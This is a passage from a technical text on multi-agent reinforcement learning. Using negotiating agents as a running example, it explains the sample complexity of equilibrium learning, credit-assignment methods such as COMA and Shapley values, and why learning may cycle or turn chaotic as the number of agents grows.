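Theorists have studied the exploration problem by asking how much data a method needs to reach an approximate equilibrium, in which no agent can gain more than ε by deviating. A method's *sample complexity* is the number of samples that guarantees this result with high probability. A sample may be one episode or one query to a simulator, depending on the setting.

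The most direct method is to try every joint action in every state often enough to estimate what happens next, and then solve the estimated game. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, give its sample complexity, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, as

$$\frac{S H^4 \prod_i A_i}{\varepsilon^2}$$

where S is the number of states, H the number of steps in an episode and $A_i$ the number of actions of agent i. The product of the $A_i$ is kⁿ when every agent has k actions. This supports the counting argument, but only for methods that sample every joint action.

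V-learning (Jin, Liu and colleagues, *V-Learning*, 2021) lets every agent learn separately, so no agent has to estimate the value of a combination of actions or even see what the others did. Each agent stores an estimate of its future reward from each state, and probabilities for its own actions. It treats the choice in each state as an *adversarial bandit* problem, in which a learner repeatedly picks among options whose payoffs can change in any way, and sees only the payoff of the option it picked. Good algorithms for this problem guarantee that the learner does nearly as well as if it had always picked the best single option, even when the payoffs change because other agents are learning.

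The number of episodes V-learning needs grows as $H^5 S A/\varepsilon^2$, where A is the largest number of actions that any one agent has. For ten agents with ten actions each, the factor that depends on actions falls from 10 billion to 10. The table shows the same factor for 27 agents with nine actions each. It also includes Q-FTRL, a later method that Chen and colleagues describe. Each agent in Q-FTRL also learns about its own actions, but the method needs a simulator that can start from any state.

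| Method | What it finds | Growth with action counts | Factor for 27 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the whole game | Nash or coarse correlated equilibrium | Product | 5.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Q-FTRL | Coarse correlated equilibrium | Sum | 243 |
| V-learning | Coarse correlated equilibrium | Largest | 9 |
| V-learning, stricter version | Correlated equilibrium | Largest, squared | 81 |

Chen and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the number of samples any method needs to guarantee success in every game, and this bound grows with the size of the largest action set. They conjecture that some method can match the bound, including its dependence on the length of an episode, but the question is open.

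Recent work extends these results to agents that must cope with errors in the simulator. In a *robust* game, each agent judges a policy by its worst result over a range of environments close to the simulated one. *Breaking the Joint Action Space Dependence in Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, 2026) gives a method for a standard type of robust game whose sample complexity also grows only with the size of the largest action set. Earlier guarantees for that type of game either grew with the product of the agents' action set sizes or needed extra conditions. The new method needs more samples when high accuracy matters, because the number grows with 1/ε⁴ instead of 1/ε², where ε is the permitted error. Halving ε therefore takes 16 times as many samples instead of four.

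### What the guarantees leave out

V-learning and Q-FTRL avoid exponential growth partly by aiming for a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, which is easier to find than a Nash equilibrium. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, a mediator recommends an action to each agent, and no agent can gain by deciding in advance to ignore the recommendations. This is weaker than the correlated equilibrium in the Chicken example, where each agent still wants to follow the advice after hearing it. Both kinds of equilibrium allow correlated actions, so the agents need a mediator or some other common signal when they act. *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games* (Foster, Golowich and Kakade, 2023) notes that V-learning needs a shared source of random numbers after training to produce its equilibrium. Rival firms that deploy 27 negotiators independently would not have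 such a source unless they agreed to set one up.

A Nash equilibrium needs no such signal, but finding one can take exponentially many samples. *When Can We Learn General-Sum Markov Games* (Song, Mei and Bai, 2021) cites a proof that this is true in the worst case even when each agent has only two actions, the game lasts one step and the rewards contain no noise. Even when the game is fully known, computing a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard, and researchers believe no efficient general algorithm exists for problems in that class.

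Central control does not remove this difficulty. Foster and colleagues considered a sequence of policies in which the agents act independently and each agent's *regret* becomes small. Regret is the gap between what an agent earned and what the best fixed policy in hindsight would have earned. They proved that finding such a sequence in an unknown game can take a number of episodes exponential in n, even if one algorithm controls all the agents.

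Learning can be much easier in a *potential game*, where a single function rises or falls by exactly as much as an agent's return whenever that agent alone changes its policy. The agents are then in effect all trying to increase the same function. Song and colleagues give a method that finds an approximate Nash equilibrium in these games, using a number of samples that grows with the sum of the agents' action counts. Chicken is a potential game, and its function is 0 when both agents stand firm, 1 when both concede and 2 when only one concedes. But a negotiation with many rounds and private values may not have such a function.

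Private information makes the problem harder. When agents share a goal but see different things, finding the best separate policies typically takes exponential time (Parr, 2024, *Multi-agent RL*). In *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games*, Jordan and Kamgarpour (2026) found a case where the work needed does not grow exponentially with the number of agents. Their agents learn separately, without communicating, and base their decisions on a limited window of recent observations. The method requires a potential game in which old observations quickly lose their relevance. It also requires that each agent's actions affect only its own state, although they can affect everyone's rewards. Negotiation usually violates the condition on states, because a deal changes the money or stock of both parties.

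### When each agent's own actions multiply

The favourable results also depend on the largest number of actions that any one agent has, so they help only if that number stays small as n grows. In all-pairs negotiation with nine possible offers per counterpart, each of the 27 agents chooses among about 6.5 × 10²⁴ bundles of offers. V-learning avoids depending on the even larger number of joint actions, but the number of bundles per agent is still far beyond any training budget. The lower bound also grows with the largest action set, so no method that works for every game can avoid this dependence. A practical method has to use some structure in the negotiation, such as the fact that many bundles are nearly equivalent.

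Giving each of the 702 offers its own small learner, rewarded with its negotiator's profit, shrinks the largest action set back to nine members but weakens the guarantee. No negotiator can gain by changing how it deals with one counterpart, but it might still gain by changing several offers together. The outcome worth 7 in the Climbing game has the same weakness, since neither agent can improve on it alone but both would gain by switching together.

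Like the central learner that stopped at 175, a network with a separate group of outputs for each counterpart draws each offer independently. This limitation does no harm if the deals are unrelated, but it can if one deal makes another worthless.

### Buying one unit from 26 sellers

Suppose a buyer wants exactly one unit of a product, and 26 identical sellers each offer one at the same good price. The buyer's network has a separate accept-or-reject output for each seller. If it treats the sellers alike, the best it can do is accept each offer with probability 1/26, so that it buys one unit on average. The chance of buying exactly one is

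$$26 \times \frac{1}{26} \times \left(\frac{25}{26}\right)^{25} \approx 0.375$$

| Units bought | Probability |
|---|---|
| None | 36% |
| Exactly one | 38% |
| Two or more | 26% |

The buyer therefore gets the wrong number of units more than 60% of the time, even though every seller is willing to sell. More training cannot fix this as long as the buyer treats all sellers alike and makes each choice independently.

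The buyer can avoid the loss by always accepting seller 7 and rejecting the rest. Separate outputs can represent this policy, because choices made without randomness don't need to be correlated. If the other agents' policies are fixed, the buyer also loses nothing by being predictable, because some deterministic policy is always a best response, as Jin and colleagues note. Training can also move towards such a policy gradually. If the buyer accepts one seller with probability 50% and each of the others with probability 2%, its chance of buying exactly one unit is already 46%.

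But the buyer needs some randomness during training to discover which offers are good, and it pays for extra or missing units while it explores. Predictability can also cause problems when several buyers are learning. If each seller has only one unit and every buyer settles on seller 7, all but one will go without. They would do better to spread out, and the easiest way to do that is for each buyer to pick one seller at random.

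Making the choices one after another allows a buyer to be random and still get exactly one unit. It accepts the first seller with probability 1/26. If it rejects the first, it accepts the second with probability 1/25, then the third with probability 1/24, and so on, until it accepts the last with certainty if it has not bought yet. Once it accepts an offer, it rejects all the rest. Each seller has the same 1/26 chance of making the sale, and the buyer always gets exactly one unit. In general, the probability of agent i's bundle becomes

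$$\pi_i(a_i \mid o_i) = \prod_{j \ne i} \pi_{ij}(a_{ij} \mid o_i, a_{i,<j})$$

where $a_{i,<j}$ stands for the choices that the agent has already made in this round. The only change from independent outputs is that each choice can now depend on the earlier ones. When the buyer needs just one unit, a single choice among 26 sellers would work equally well, but choosing in sequence also works for a buyer that wants ten units or, like Bob, a full set of colours.

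*Exact Reduction of Huge Action Spaces in General Reinforcement Learning* shows that splitting a large choice into a sequence of smaller ones can reduce the options at each step to as few as two, but lengthens the planning horizon. Four yes-or-no choices are enough to specify one of nine possible offers, so a bundle of 26 offers takes 104 choices. If the network instead chooses among all nine offers at each step, it runs 26 times per agent in each proposal stage, or 702 times for all 27 agents, and the 26 runs for one agent cannot happen in parallel.

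The learner must also keep track of what it has already chosen. A table with a separate entry for every partly completed bundle would need about 8 × 10²³ entries, which brings back the original problem. Summarising the earlier choices avoids this. The buyer who wants one unit only has to remember whether it has bought one, and a buyer with a budget may need to track little more than the money left and the goods still missing. If no short summary captures how the deals affect one another, the network has to learn a summary from experience.

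Choosing offers in sequence is much easier within one negotiator than across all 27. Each negotiator makes all 26 of its own offers, so it can take the earlier ones into account without sending any messages. Coordinating all 27 negotiators in the same way would require each one to reveal its information and choices to the others, or to a central controller, before each decision. A practical compromise is to train 27 separate learners, each making its own offers in sequence.

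## Noisy learning signals and the problem of assigning credit

A network can produce a bundle of 26 offers by choosing them one at a time, but the negotiator still has to learn which offers were good. Its reward also depends on what the other 26 agents did, so the same offer can lead to a profit in one episode and a loss in the next. This can happen even if no other agent is learning, because an agent with a fixed policy still draws its actions at random. Working out how much each agent or offer contributed to a reward is called *credit assignment*.

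The *variance* of a policy-gradient estimate measures how far single samples scatter around the true gradient. Averaging K samples divides the variance by K, so a signal with ten times the variance needs ten times as many samples for an equally accurate estimate.

### Rewards that require everyone to succeed

*Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu and colleagues, 2017) gave an early example of how quickly the signal can disappear. Each of n agents chooses 0 or 1, at first with equal probability. All of them receive a reward of 1 if every agent chooses 1, and nothing otherwise.

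Let $\theta_i$ be the probability that agent i chooses 1. The expected reward is the product of all n probabilities, so the true gradient for agent i is the product of the other n − 1, which starts at $0.5^{n-1}$. This is positive, so every agent should choose 1 more often. A single sample estimates the gradient as

$$\hat g_i = R \times \frac{\partial}{\partial \theta_i}\log \pi_i(a_i)$$

where R is the reward. The second factor is 2 if the agent chose 1 and −2 if it chose 0. But R is zero unless everyone chose 1, so the estimate is 2 with probability $0.5^n$ and zero the rest of the time. It is correct on average, yet almost every sample leaves the policies unchanged.

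| Agents | Chance that a sample points the right way | Average of the estimate divided by its standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 4 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 0.031 |
| 27 | 1 in 134 million | 0.000086 |

Each 40,000-episode RICE-N run had 800,000 steps. With 27 agents, a run of that length would have about a 0.6% chance of producing even one reward. As Lowe and colleagues note, the variance falls as the number of agents grows, because nearly all the samples are zero. Learning is so slow because the average falls faster than the variance.

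(The paper states the result for a reward that agents earn whenever they all match, but its proof uses the version above. If matching on either action earned the reward, the true gradient would start at zero and no direction would be the right one.)

Lowe and colleagues call the example "somewhat artificial", but something close to it can happen in negotiation. A buyer who needs a different part from each of 26 suppliers, and can't use any part without the rest, earns nothing until all 26 agree.

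### Rewards that add up over many deals

Usually an agent can profit from one deal while others fail. Suppose its reward is the sum of its profits from m independent deals, each with a standard deviation of σ, and it wants to know whether a firmer offer to one counterpart would raise its expected profit by d. It tries the old and the new offer in K episodes each and compares the average rewards. All m deals add noise to both averages, so the difference between them has a standard error of $\sqrt{2m\sigma^2/K}$. For d to be twice the standard error, the agent needs

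$$K = \frac{8m\sigma^2}{d^2}$$

episodes with each offer. If σ is 20 and d is 5, that is 128 episodes when the agent has one deal and 3,328 when it has 26. The number grows in proportion to m, which is far better than doubling with every added agent. The same episodes can also test all 26 offers at once, provided that the agent varies them independently.

The calculation underestimates the number of episodes needed if the deals rise and fall together. With a correlation of 0.1 between every pair of deals, the variance of the total is 91 times that of a single deal instead of 26 times, and the agent needs 11,648 episodes with each offer. A critic can remove some of this shared noise if it can observe the cause, such as a rise in the price of raw materials.

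### What theory and measurements show

Kuba, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, proved a limit on how much noise other agents can add when all agents share one reward. They compared two kinds of critic. One scores an agent's own action, averaged over what the others might do. The other scores the particular joint action that the agents took. If both critics are exact, then

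$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat g_i^{\,\text{joint}}) - \operatorname{Var}(\hat g_i^{\,\text{own}}) \le (n-1)\,\frac{(MB)^2}{1-\gamma^2}$$

where M is the largest advantage, positive or negative, that any agent's action can have, B is the largest possible size of the gradient of agent i's log-probability, and γ is the discount factor. The limit is 26 times as high for 27 agents as for two. This is a ceiling, so the actual noise may grow more slowly. A tighter version of the result adds up the other agents' effects one by one, and agents whose actions make no difference to the reward add nothing.

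The result seems to conflict with the reasoning behind MADDPG, the algorithm that Lowe and colleagues introduced, in which each agent has a critic that sees everyone's actions. They expected such a critic to reduce noise. Both views can be right. Rewards are easier to predict when the critic knows what everyone did, so the critic itself learns from cleaner data. But its scores then vary with the other agents' random choices, and this variation enters the policy gradient unless something removes it. (Kuba and colleagues analysed policies that choose at random, while MADDPG's are deterministic.)

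An experiment by Lowe and colleagues shows why a critic may need to know what other agents did. A speaker sees which of three landmarks is the target, and a listener has to move there. If the speaker names the right landmark but the listener goes to the wrong one, the speaker is penalised for a correct message. After 25,000 episodes, listeners trained with MADDPG reached the target 84% of the time, against 32% for the same kind of learner with separate critics. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* reports that MADDPG is no longer widely used, although many later methods adopted its centralised critic.

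More recent measurements suggest that noise does grow with the number of agents. Yang and Liu (2026), in *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, used a one-step game in which n agents each send one unit of demand to one of n resources and share the penalty for congestion. The game is simple enough that the gradient can be calculated exactly. The variance of the standard gradient estimate rose from 8.9 with five agents to about 5,700 with 1,500 agents, a 640-fold increase for a 300-fold increase in agents.

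Yang and Liu's remedy is to give each agent a second signal from an engineering model of the system, such as a formula for how evenly to load a set of servers. This signal shows whether the agent's own action moved the system towards the efficient state, and its variance levelled off at about 2. With two agents assigning jobs to servers, the method did about as well as two standard versions of PPO. With ten agents, it scored −9.7, while the others scored about −29 despite training 2.5 times as long. That gap can't be attributed to noise alone, because the guided agents also had information that the others lacked. The method also requires a known target that is good for the whole group. Rival negotiators have no such target for the price, and steering them towards one would fix the price they are supposed to negotiate.

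### Rewarding each deal separately

A negotiator usually knows the profit from each deal as well as the total, so training can judge each offer by its own deal. Suppose one deal earns 5 more than expected while the other 25 together earn 60 less. Training on the total gives the good offer an advantage of −55 and makes it less likely, even though its advantage on its own deal is +5. If the deals are independent, judging each offer by its own deal brings the number of episodes in the earlier calculation back from 3,328 to 128.

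Syed and Bai (2025), in *Structured Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a similar idea for teams whose reward is a sum of local rewards. They trace which local rewards an agent's action can affect, now or later, and leave the rest out of its critic, which doesn't change the true gradient. They also derive upper and lower bounds on how much this reduces variance, assuming unbiased critics. In a task with nine warehouses, their method learned faster and varied less between runs than methods whose critics left nothing out.

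Credit is hard to assign because one agent's actions can affect many others. If agent 5 buys the last of agent 9's stock, agent 9 has nothing left for agent 14, who may turn to someone else. Syed and Bai show that even when each agent directly affects only a neighbour, the links can eventually connect everyone. Their critic counts only effects within a few steps, which makes it smaller but no longer exact.

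Per-deal rewards can also be badly wrong when an agent's own deals affect one another. For example, a buyer that needs only one unit, worth 100, might accept two offers at 60 each. Each deal looks like a profit of 40, but the buyer has paid 120 for something worth 100 and lost 20. If trained on per-deal rewards, it would learn to keep buying both.

### Counterfactual baselines

A *counterfactual baseline* allows for such links by asking how the agent would have done with a different action while everything else stayed the same. The best-known method of this kind is COMA, short for counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients, which dates from 2018. It works as follows:

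1. The critic estimates the return from the joint action that the agents took.
2. Keeping the other agents' actions fixed, it estimates the return for each action that agent i could have taken.
3. The average of these estimates, weighted by agent i's own probabilities, is the baseline.
4. The advantage is the first estimate minus the baseline.

In symbols,

$$A_i = Q(s, a) - \sum_{a_i'} \pi_i(a_i' \mid o_i)\, Q(s, a_{-i}, a_i')$$

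where $a_{-i}$ stands for the other agents' actions. Suppose an agent chooses between a firm and a soft offer with equal probability, and the other agents' choices are equally likely to help or hurt it. An ordinary baseline is the average over all four cases, which is 10.

| Other agents' choices | Return from firm offer | Return from soft offer | Advantage of firm offer, ordinary baseline | Advantage of firm offer, counterfactual baseline |
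|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 40 | 30 | +30 | +5 |
| Harmful | −10 | −20 | −20 | +5 |

Both baselines give an average advantage of +5, but only the counterfactual baseline gives +5 every time. Kuba and colleagues proved that, with an exact critic, this baseline removes the factor n − 1 from their upper bound on the extra variance.

Yang and Liu nevertheless write that COMA's signal still has noise that grows with the number of agents. This is probably because real critics are not exact. A critic has to learn the value of joint actions from the same noisy rewards, and in all-pairs negotiation its input would cover 702 offers. Kuba and colleagues also found that COMA leaves a lot of noise from the agent's own exploration. In their example, an agent has three actions worth 2, 1 and 100 and chooses them with probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. A baseline that gives more weight to rare actions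 cut the variance from 1,015 to 673. When they added this baseline to a multi-agent version of PPO, the size of the gradient varied less in all eight tasks they tried, including a combat game with 27 units on the learners' side.

No baseline can create a learning signal where there is hardly any reward. In the all-or-nothing example, an agent with a counterfactual baseline would learn something whenever the other 26 all chose 1, regardless of its own choice. This only doubles its chance of learning something, to 1 in 67 million.

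COMA assumes a team reward, but its calculation works just as well with a separate critic for each agent's own profit. A self-interested negotiator can also apply it to one offer at a time, keeping its other 25 offers fixed. This is valid if the negotiator draws its offers independently, but if it chooses them in sequence, later offers depend on earlier ones, and keeping the later ones fixed would bias the gradient.

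### Difference rewards and Shapley values

A *difference reward* is the team's reward minus what the team would have received if one agent had done something neutral, such as making no offer. Calculating it requires knowing the reward function or running the simulator a second time. It compares the agent's action with one fixed alternative, whereas a counterfactual baseline uses an average over the agent's policy.

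Difference rewards need not add up to the team's reward. If a buyer and a seller gain 60 from a deal that neither could make alone, each has a difference reward of 60. The *Shapley value*, from cooperative game theory, divides the total exactly. It imagines the members joining one at a time and averages, over every possible order, how much the total changes when member i joins:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \not\ni i} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\bigr)$$

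Here C is any group, or *coalition*, without member i, and v(C) is what that group could earn. The buyer and seller get 30 each. *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds on a proof that this formula gives the only division with three properties: the shares add up to the total, members who contribute equally get equal shares, and the shares from two separate games can be added together. Computing it exactly requires the value of every coalition, and n members form 2ⁿ − 1 coalitions (seven for three agents, about 134 million for 27), so practical methods have to sample coalitions or approximate their values.

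Both methods were designed for teams, but they can also be applied to a single negotiator by treating its offers as the team members and its own profit as the team's total reward. The table shows all four methods applied to the buyer who accepted two offers when it needed one, assuming it had a 50% chance of accepting each.

| Method | Credit for accepting one of the two offers | Extra work for one agent with 26 offers |
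|---|---|---|
| Per-deal reward | 100 − 60 = 40 | None |
| Counterfactual baseline | −20 − (0.5 × −20 + 0.5 × 40) = −30 | 234 critic estimates, with nine options per offer |
| Difference reward | −20 − 40 = −60 | 26 extra simulations |
| Shapley value | 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × −60 = −10 | 67 million combinations of offers |

Every method except the per-deal reward discourages the double purchase. With 26 linked offers, exact Shapley values take too much computation, but a counterfactual baseline or difference rewards are practical.

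Using these methods to divide profits among rival negotiators raises a different problem. Suppose a machine costs its seller 40 and is worth 100 to each of two buyers, and the first buyer gets it.

| | Seller | Buyer 1 | Buyer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own profit at a price of 90 | 50 | 10 | 0 |
| Own profit at a price of 50 | 10 | 50 | 0 |
| Difference reward at either price | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value at either price | 40 | 10 | 10 |

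These shares depend only on the total profit, which the price doesn't change. Agents trained on them, like a central learner that maximises total profit, would have no incentive to bargain over the price. Self-interested negotiators should therefore learn from their own profit, and use credit assignment only to work out which of their actions produced it.

### Value errors that add up

Wang and colleagues tried to get the benefits of Shapley values without listing coalitions. They studied teams in which only some of the agents were learning and the rest followed policies from earlier training. Their method, Shapley Machine, trains an estimate of each agent's share of the team's future reward and pushes the estimates to satisfy the three properties. At each step, agent i receives

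$$R_t - \alpha \sum_{j \ne i} \bigl(V_j(s_t) - \gamma V_j(s_{t+1})\bigr)$$

where $R_t$ is the team's reward, $V_j$ is the estimated value for agent j, and α is a small weight, set to 0.01. The term in brackets estimates how much of the reward belongs to agent j, so the formula subtracts the other agents' shares.

The method generally learned well in tasks with three to five agents but was less stable in combat tasks with eight and ten. Wang and colleagues traced the instability to the rewards from this formula. They suspect that errors in the value estimates accumulate as agents are added, though they did not measure the errors directly. This is plausible, since with 27 agents each reward would contain 26 value differences, each with its own error. If these errors were equally large, the combined error would be about five times that of one difference if they were independent, and 26 times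 if they all had the same sign. Because the agents share a network, their errors may well be related.

The theory behind the method also still involves coalitions, since the longest look-ahead used in training depends on how many there are. With eight and ten agents, Wang and colleagues had to cap the look-ahead at the length of an episode, which they describe as a key limitation.

Clipping the value loss limits how far the value estimates can move in one update. With both eight and ten agents, this helped stabilise training for the version of Shapley Machine whose agents also learn to predict their teammates' behaviour, but the version without such predictions stayed unstable. Clipping also slowed learning or lowered performance in the smaller tasks, so the experiments used it only in the larger ones.

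## Why learning may never settle when many agents adapt at once

Even with enough samples to make the learning signal perfectly accurate, 27 negotiators may fail to settle. Each agent adapts to what the other 26 are doing now, but they are adapting too, so a good response may be out of date by the time the agent has learned it. Researchers call this problem *non-stationarity*.

### What changes when the others learn

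The rules of a Markov game stay the same throughout training. What changes is the environment that a single agent experiences, because that environment includes the other agents' policies. If agent i takes action $a_i$ in state s, its chance of reaching state s′ and its expected reward are

$$P_i(s' \mid s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \Bigl(\prod_{j \ne i} \pi_j(a_j \mid s)\Bigr)\, T(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i})$$

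$$r_i(s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \Bigl(\prod_{j \ne i} \pi_j(a_j \mid s)\Bigr)\, R_i(s, a_i, a_{-i})$$

Both are averages over the other agents' possible actions, weighted by how likely those actions are. T and $R_i$ are fixed, but the weights change whenever another agent updates its policy.

Suppose a buyer who values a machine at 100 can offer 70 or 80, and the seller is also learning.

| | Seller accepts 70 | Seller accepts 80 | Expected profit from offering 70 | Expected profit from offering 80 |
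|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the seller's update | 80% | 95% | 24 | 19 |
| After the seller's update | 50% | 90% | 15 | 18 |

The buyer has just learned to offer 70, and now 80 is better.

With more agents, more of these changes happen at once. *Trust Region Bounds for Decentralized PPO Under Non-stationarity* (Sun, Devlin and colleagues, 2022) showed that the change in one agent's transitions is a sum of n parts, one for each agent's update. PPO's usual theoretical guarantee of steady improvement assumes a fixed environment, so it no longer holds when each agent limits only its own policy change. Sun and colleagues proved a replacement for teams with a shared reward. It includes a penalty that can grow as n²d, where d is the limit on how far any agent's policy moves in one update. Going from two agents to 27 could make the penalty 182 times as large, unless each agent takes smaller steps.

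This is a worst case, but in their experiments the best clipping range also depended strongly on the number of agents, so a range that works for two negotiators may be too wide for 27.

### Why old experience misleads

Many reinforcement learning methods keep a *replay memory*, which stores past steps so the agent can learn from them again. A record of a seller accepting an offer of 70 stays useful if the seller's policy is fixed, but if the seller is also learning, the record may show behaviour it has since abandoned.

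Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues (2017), in *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tried two remedies. The first gives each record a weight that depends on how likely the other agents would be to act the same way today:

$$w = \prod_{j \ne i} \frac{\pi_j^{\text{now}}(a_j \mid s)}{\pi_j^{\text{then}}(a_j \mid s)}$$

This correction is exact if the agents see the full state, but the product varies more widely as n grows. If each of 26 other agents is now 5% less likely to repeat its action, the weight is 0.26, and if each is 5% more likely, it is 3.6. In all-pairs negotiation, the other agents' actions contain 676 offers, and if each offer has become 5% less likely, the weight is about 10⁻¹⁵. To control the weights, Foerster and colleagues limited them to between 0.01 and 2 and took the (n − 1)th root. With 27 agents, that root would turn 0.26 back into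 0.95, which removes most of the correction.

The second remedy adds a *fingerprint* to each record, consisting of the training iteration and the rate at which agents were trying random actions. The network can then learn that the same situation had a different value early in training.

Foerster and colleagues tested both methods on StarCraft battles with teams of three and five learning agents. Fingerprints greatly improved networks without a memory of earlier steps, while the weights helped only slightly. Networks with a memory gained less, probably because they could already recognise experience from early in training by the agents' erratic movements. Even uncorrected replay did better than no replay, so using stale data can be better than having less data. PPO largely avoids stale data by discarding each batch after a few updates, but it therefore constantly needs new episodes.

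### Noise, cycles and different equilibria

A reward curve that won't settle may only be noisy, and a flat one doesn't prove that the agents have stopped changing. A simple market shows how a flat curve can hide a cycle. Many buyers repeatedly choose between two identical sellers, each of whom raises its price in proportion to the number of buyers it attracts. Metaxas and Sapsis (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Learning in Population Games under Extreme Events*, describe a standard model of such situations. If x is the share of buyers who choose the first seller, the share in the next round is

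$$x' = \frac{x}{x + (1-x)\,e^{\,n\lambda(x - 1/2)}}$$

where n is the size of the crowd and λ measures how strongly buyers react to a difference in price. A bigger crowd creates bigger price differences, so n multiplies λ. The even split is stable only if nλ is at most 8.

Suppose 60% of the buyers start with the first seller. If nλ is 4, that seller's share falls to 50.1% in one round and stays near half. With four times as many buyers and the same λ, the share goes from 60% to 23%, then 96%, then 1%, and eventually alternates between about 98% and 2%, because nearly everyone switches to whichever seller was cheap in the last round. Buyers then pay about 92% more on average than they would with an even split. This average price is the same in both halves of the cycle, so a graph of it is flat despite the switching.

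The buyers could avoid this by learning more slowly. The limit on λ would be about 0.30 for 27 buyers and 0.04 for 189, though the model is only a rough guide for small groups because it treats buyers as a continuous crowd.

If the sellers raise their prices at different rates, learning can become *chaotic*, meaning it moves irregularly and never settles into a simple repeating pattern. Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2025) proved in *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* that this always happens if all the agents learn fast enough, even if they start with different policies and learn at different speeds. If they all learn slowly enough, they reach an equilibrium. Convergence therefore depends on small steps even in this market, which is a potential game, one of the classes in which separate learners have the best guarantees.

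Bielawski and colleagues also proved that the share of the population choosing each option, averaged over time, converges to its equilibrium value even when the share itself varies chaotically. A graph of that average would make it look as if the agents had found the equilibrium, but in the paper's example the average cost to the population was higher than at equilibrium.

Training can also settle completely, but on different outcomes in different runs. In the bargaining version of Chicken, one run may end with the first agent holding firm and earning 7 while the other earns 2, and another may end with the roles reversed. If both outcomes are equally common, each agent averages 4.5 across runs, close to the 4.67 it would earn in the random equilibrium, even though neither run reached that equilibrium.

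| What is happening | Reward curve | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Jumps around a steady average | The jumps shrink when each point averages more episodes |
| Cycling or chaos | Wavy, irregular or flat | The agents' policies keep changing |
| Different equilibria | Flat within each run | Policies stop changing, but different agents do well in different runs |

In the RICE-N results, rewards varied far more between runs with negotiation than without it. But we can't tell from five final scores per condition whether the regions had reached different equilibria, were still cycling, or just had noisier rewards.

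### Random games with more players

Chicken and the two-seller market are special cases. To find out what is typical, Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, generated games with random payoffs and let the players learn by repeating each game many times. Every player keeps a score for each of its actions and updates all the scores after each round:

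$$Q_i(a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_i(a) + r_i(a)$$

Here $r_i(a)$ is the average payoff that action a would earn against the other players' current policies, and α is the rate at which the player forgets earlier rounds. The player chooses action a with a probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q_i(a)}$, so a higher β makes the player favour high-scoring actions more strongly. Because the players use exact averages, there is no sampling noise, and any failure to settle comes from the learning itself.

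The outcome depends largely on the ratio α/β. When it is high, players forget quickly or choose more randomly, and they settle on the same policies wherever they start. When it is low, the outcome depends on a competition parameter, Γ, which ranges from −1, where the payoffs always sum to zero, through 0, where they are unrelated, to n − 1, where all players receive the same payoff.

Sanders and colleagues found mostly chaos when α/β was low and Γ was negative, along with regular cycles near the boundary of the stable region. When Γ was positive, players settled on one of several outcomes, depending on where they started. Negotiation combines common and opposed interests, so either problem could occur.

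For unrelated payoffs and a very large number of actions, Sanders and colleagues derived the boundary exactly. Players reliably converge to a single outcome only if

$$\frac{\alpha}{\beta} > \sqrt{e\,(n-1)}$$

where e is about 2.718.

| Players | α/β must exceed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 3.3 |
| 27 | 8.4 |
| 189 | 22.6 |

As the number of players n increases, the boundary approaches the same formula for all negative values of Γ. The region of reliable convergence therefore shrinks towards nothing, in the sense that any fixed α/β becomes unstable once there are enough players.

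A reward curve can be misleading here too. Some runs looked chaotic for a long time and then suddenly settled. In chaotic runs, payoffs were often steady for a while before becoming volatile again, so steady payoffs do not show that learning has finished.

### How much the random games prove

The simulations covered only two to five players, with the number of actions falling from 50 to four as players were added, mainly because larger games need too much memory. A random game with 27 players and nine actions each has about 1.6 × 10²⁷ payoffs, too many for any computer to store. The claim about large groups therefore rests on the formula, which assumes infinitely many actions. With five players and four actions, the formula predicted instability at somewhat higher values of α/β than the simulations showed.

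The formula also assumes that players become more sensitive to payoffs as the group grows. In a random game, an action's average payoff is taken over every combination of the other players' actions, and the good and bad combinations largely cancel out. With 27 players and nine actions each, typical differences between actions' average payoffs are about 2.5 trillion times smaller than differences between individual payoffs. Sanders and colleagues increased β to compensate. Without this adjustment, the players would hardly respond to the differences and would settle into choosing almost at random. The result therefore applies to players who keep responding to each other as the group grows.

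Real negotiations don't usually have random payoffs. A seller's profit from one buyer may barely depend on what two other parties offer each other, whereas in a random game every player's action affects every other player's payoff.

Whether learning settles also depends on the learning rule. Sanders and colleagues studied one family of rules, although they note that a later comparison of six algorithms reached similar conclusions. *Best-response dynamics, playing sequences, and convergence to equilibrium in random games* (Heinrich, Jang and colleagues, 2021) studies a simpler rule, in which players take turns switching to the best action against the others' current actions. Players who move in a fixed order reach a *pure* Nash equilibrium, in which nobody randomises, in almost no large random games, while players who move in a random order reach one in almost all large games that have one.

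*Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games* (2026) reports a result that may help explain the difference. If there are more players than actions per player, nearly every random game with a pure equilibrium has a path of best responses to it from any other starting point. Players who respond in a random order eventually follow such a path, but those who respond in a fixed order may never do so. The 27 negotiators would outnumber the actions available to each if each had nine, but not if each bundle of 26 offers counts as an action.

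No learning rule converges to a Nash equilibrium in every game if each player ignores the others' payoffs. *Convergence and Connectivity* (Leonte, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2003 proof of this, and later work that extends the result to approximate equilibria for many kinds of learning. Negotiators with private values are in this position. Their learning can converge reliably only if the game has some special property or if a different kind of equilibrium is acceptable.

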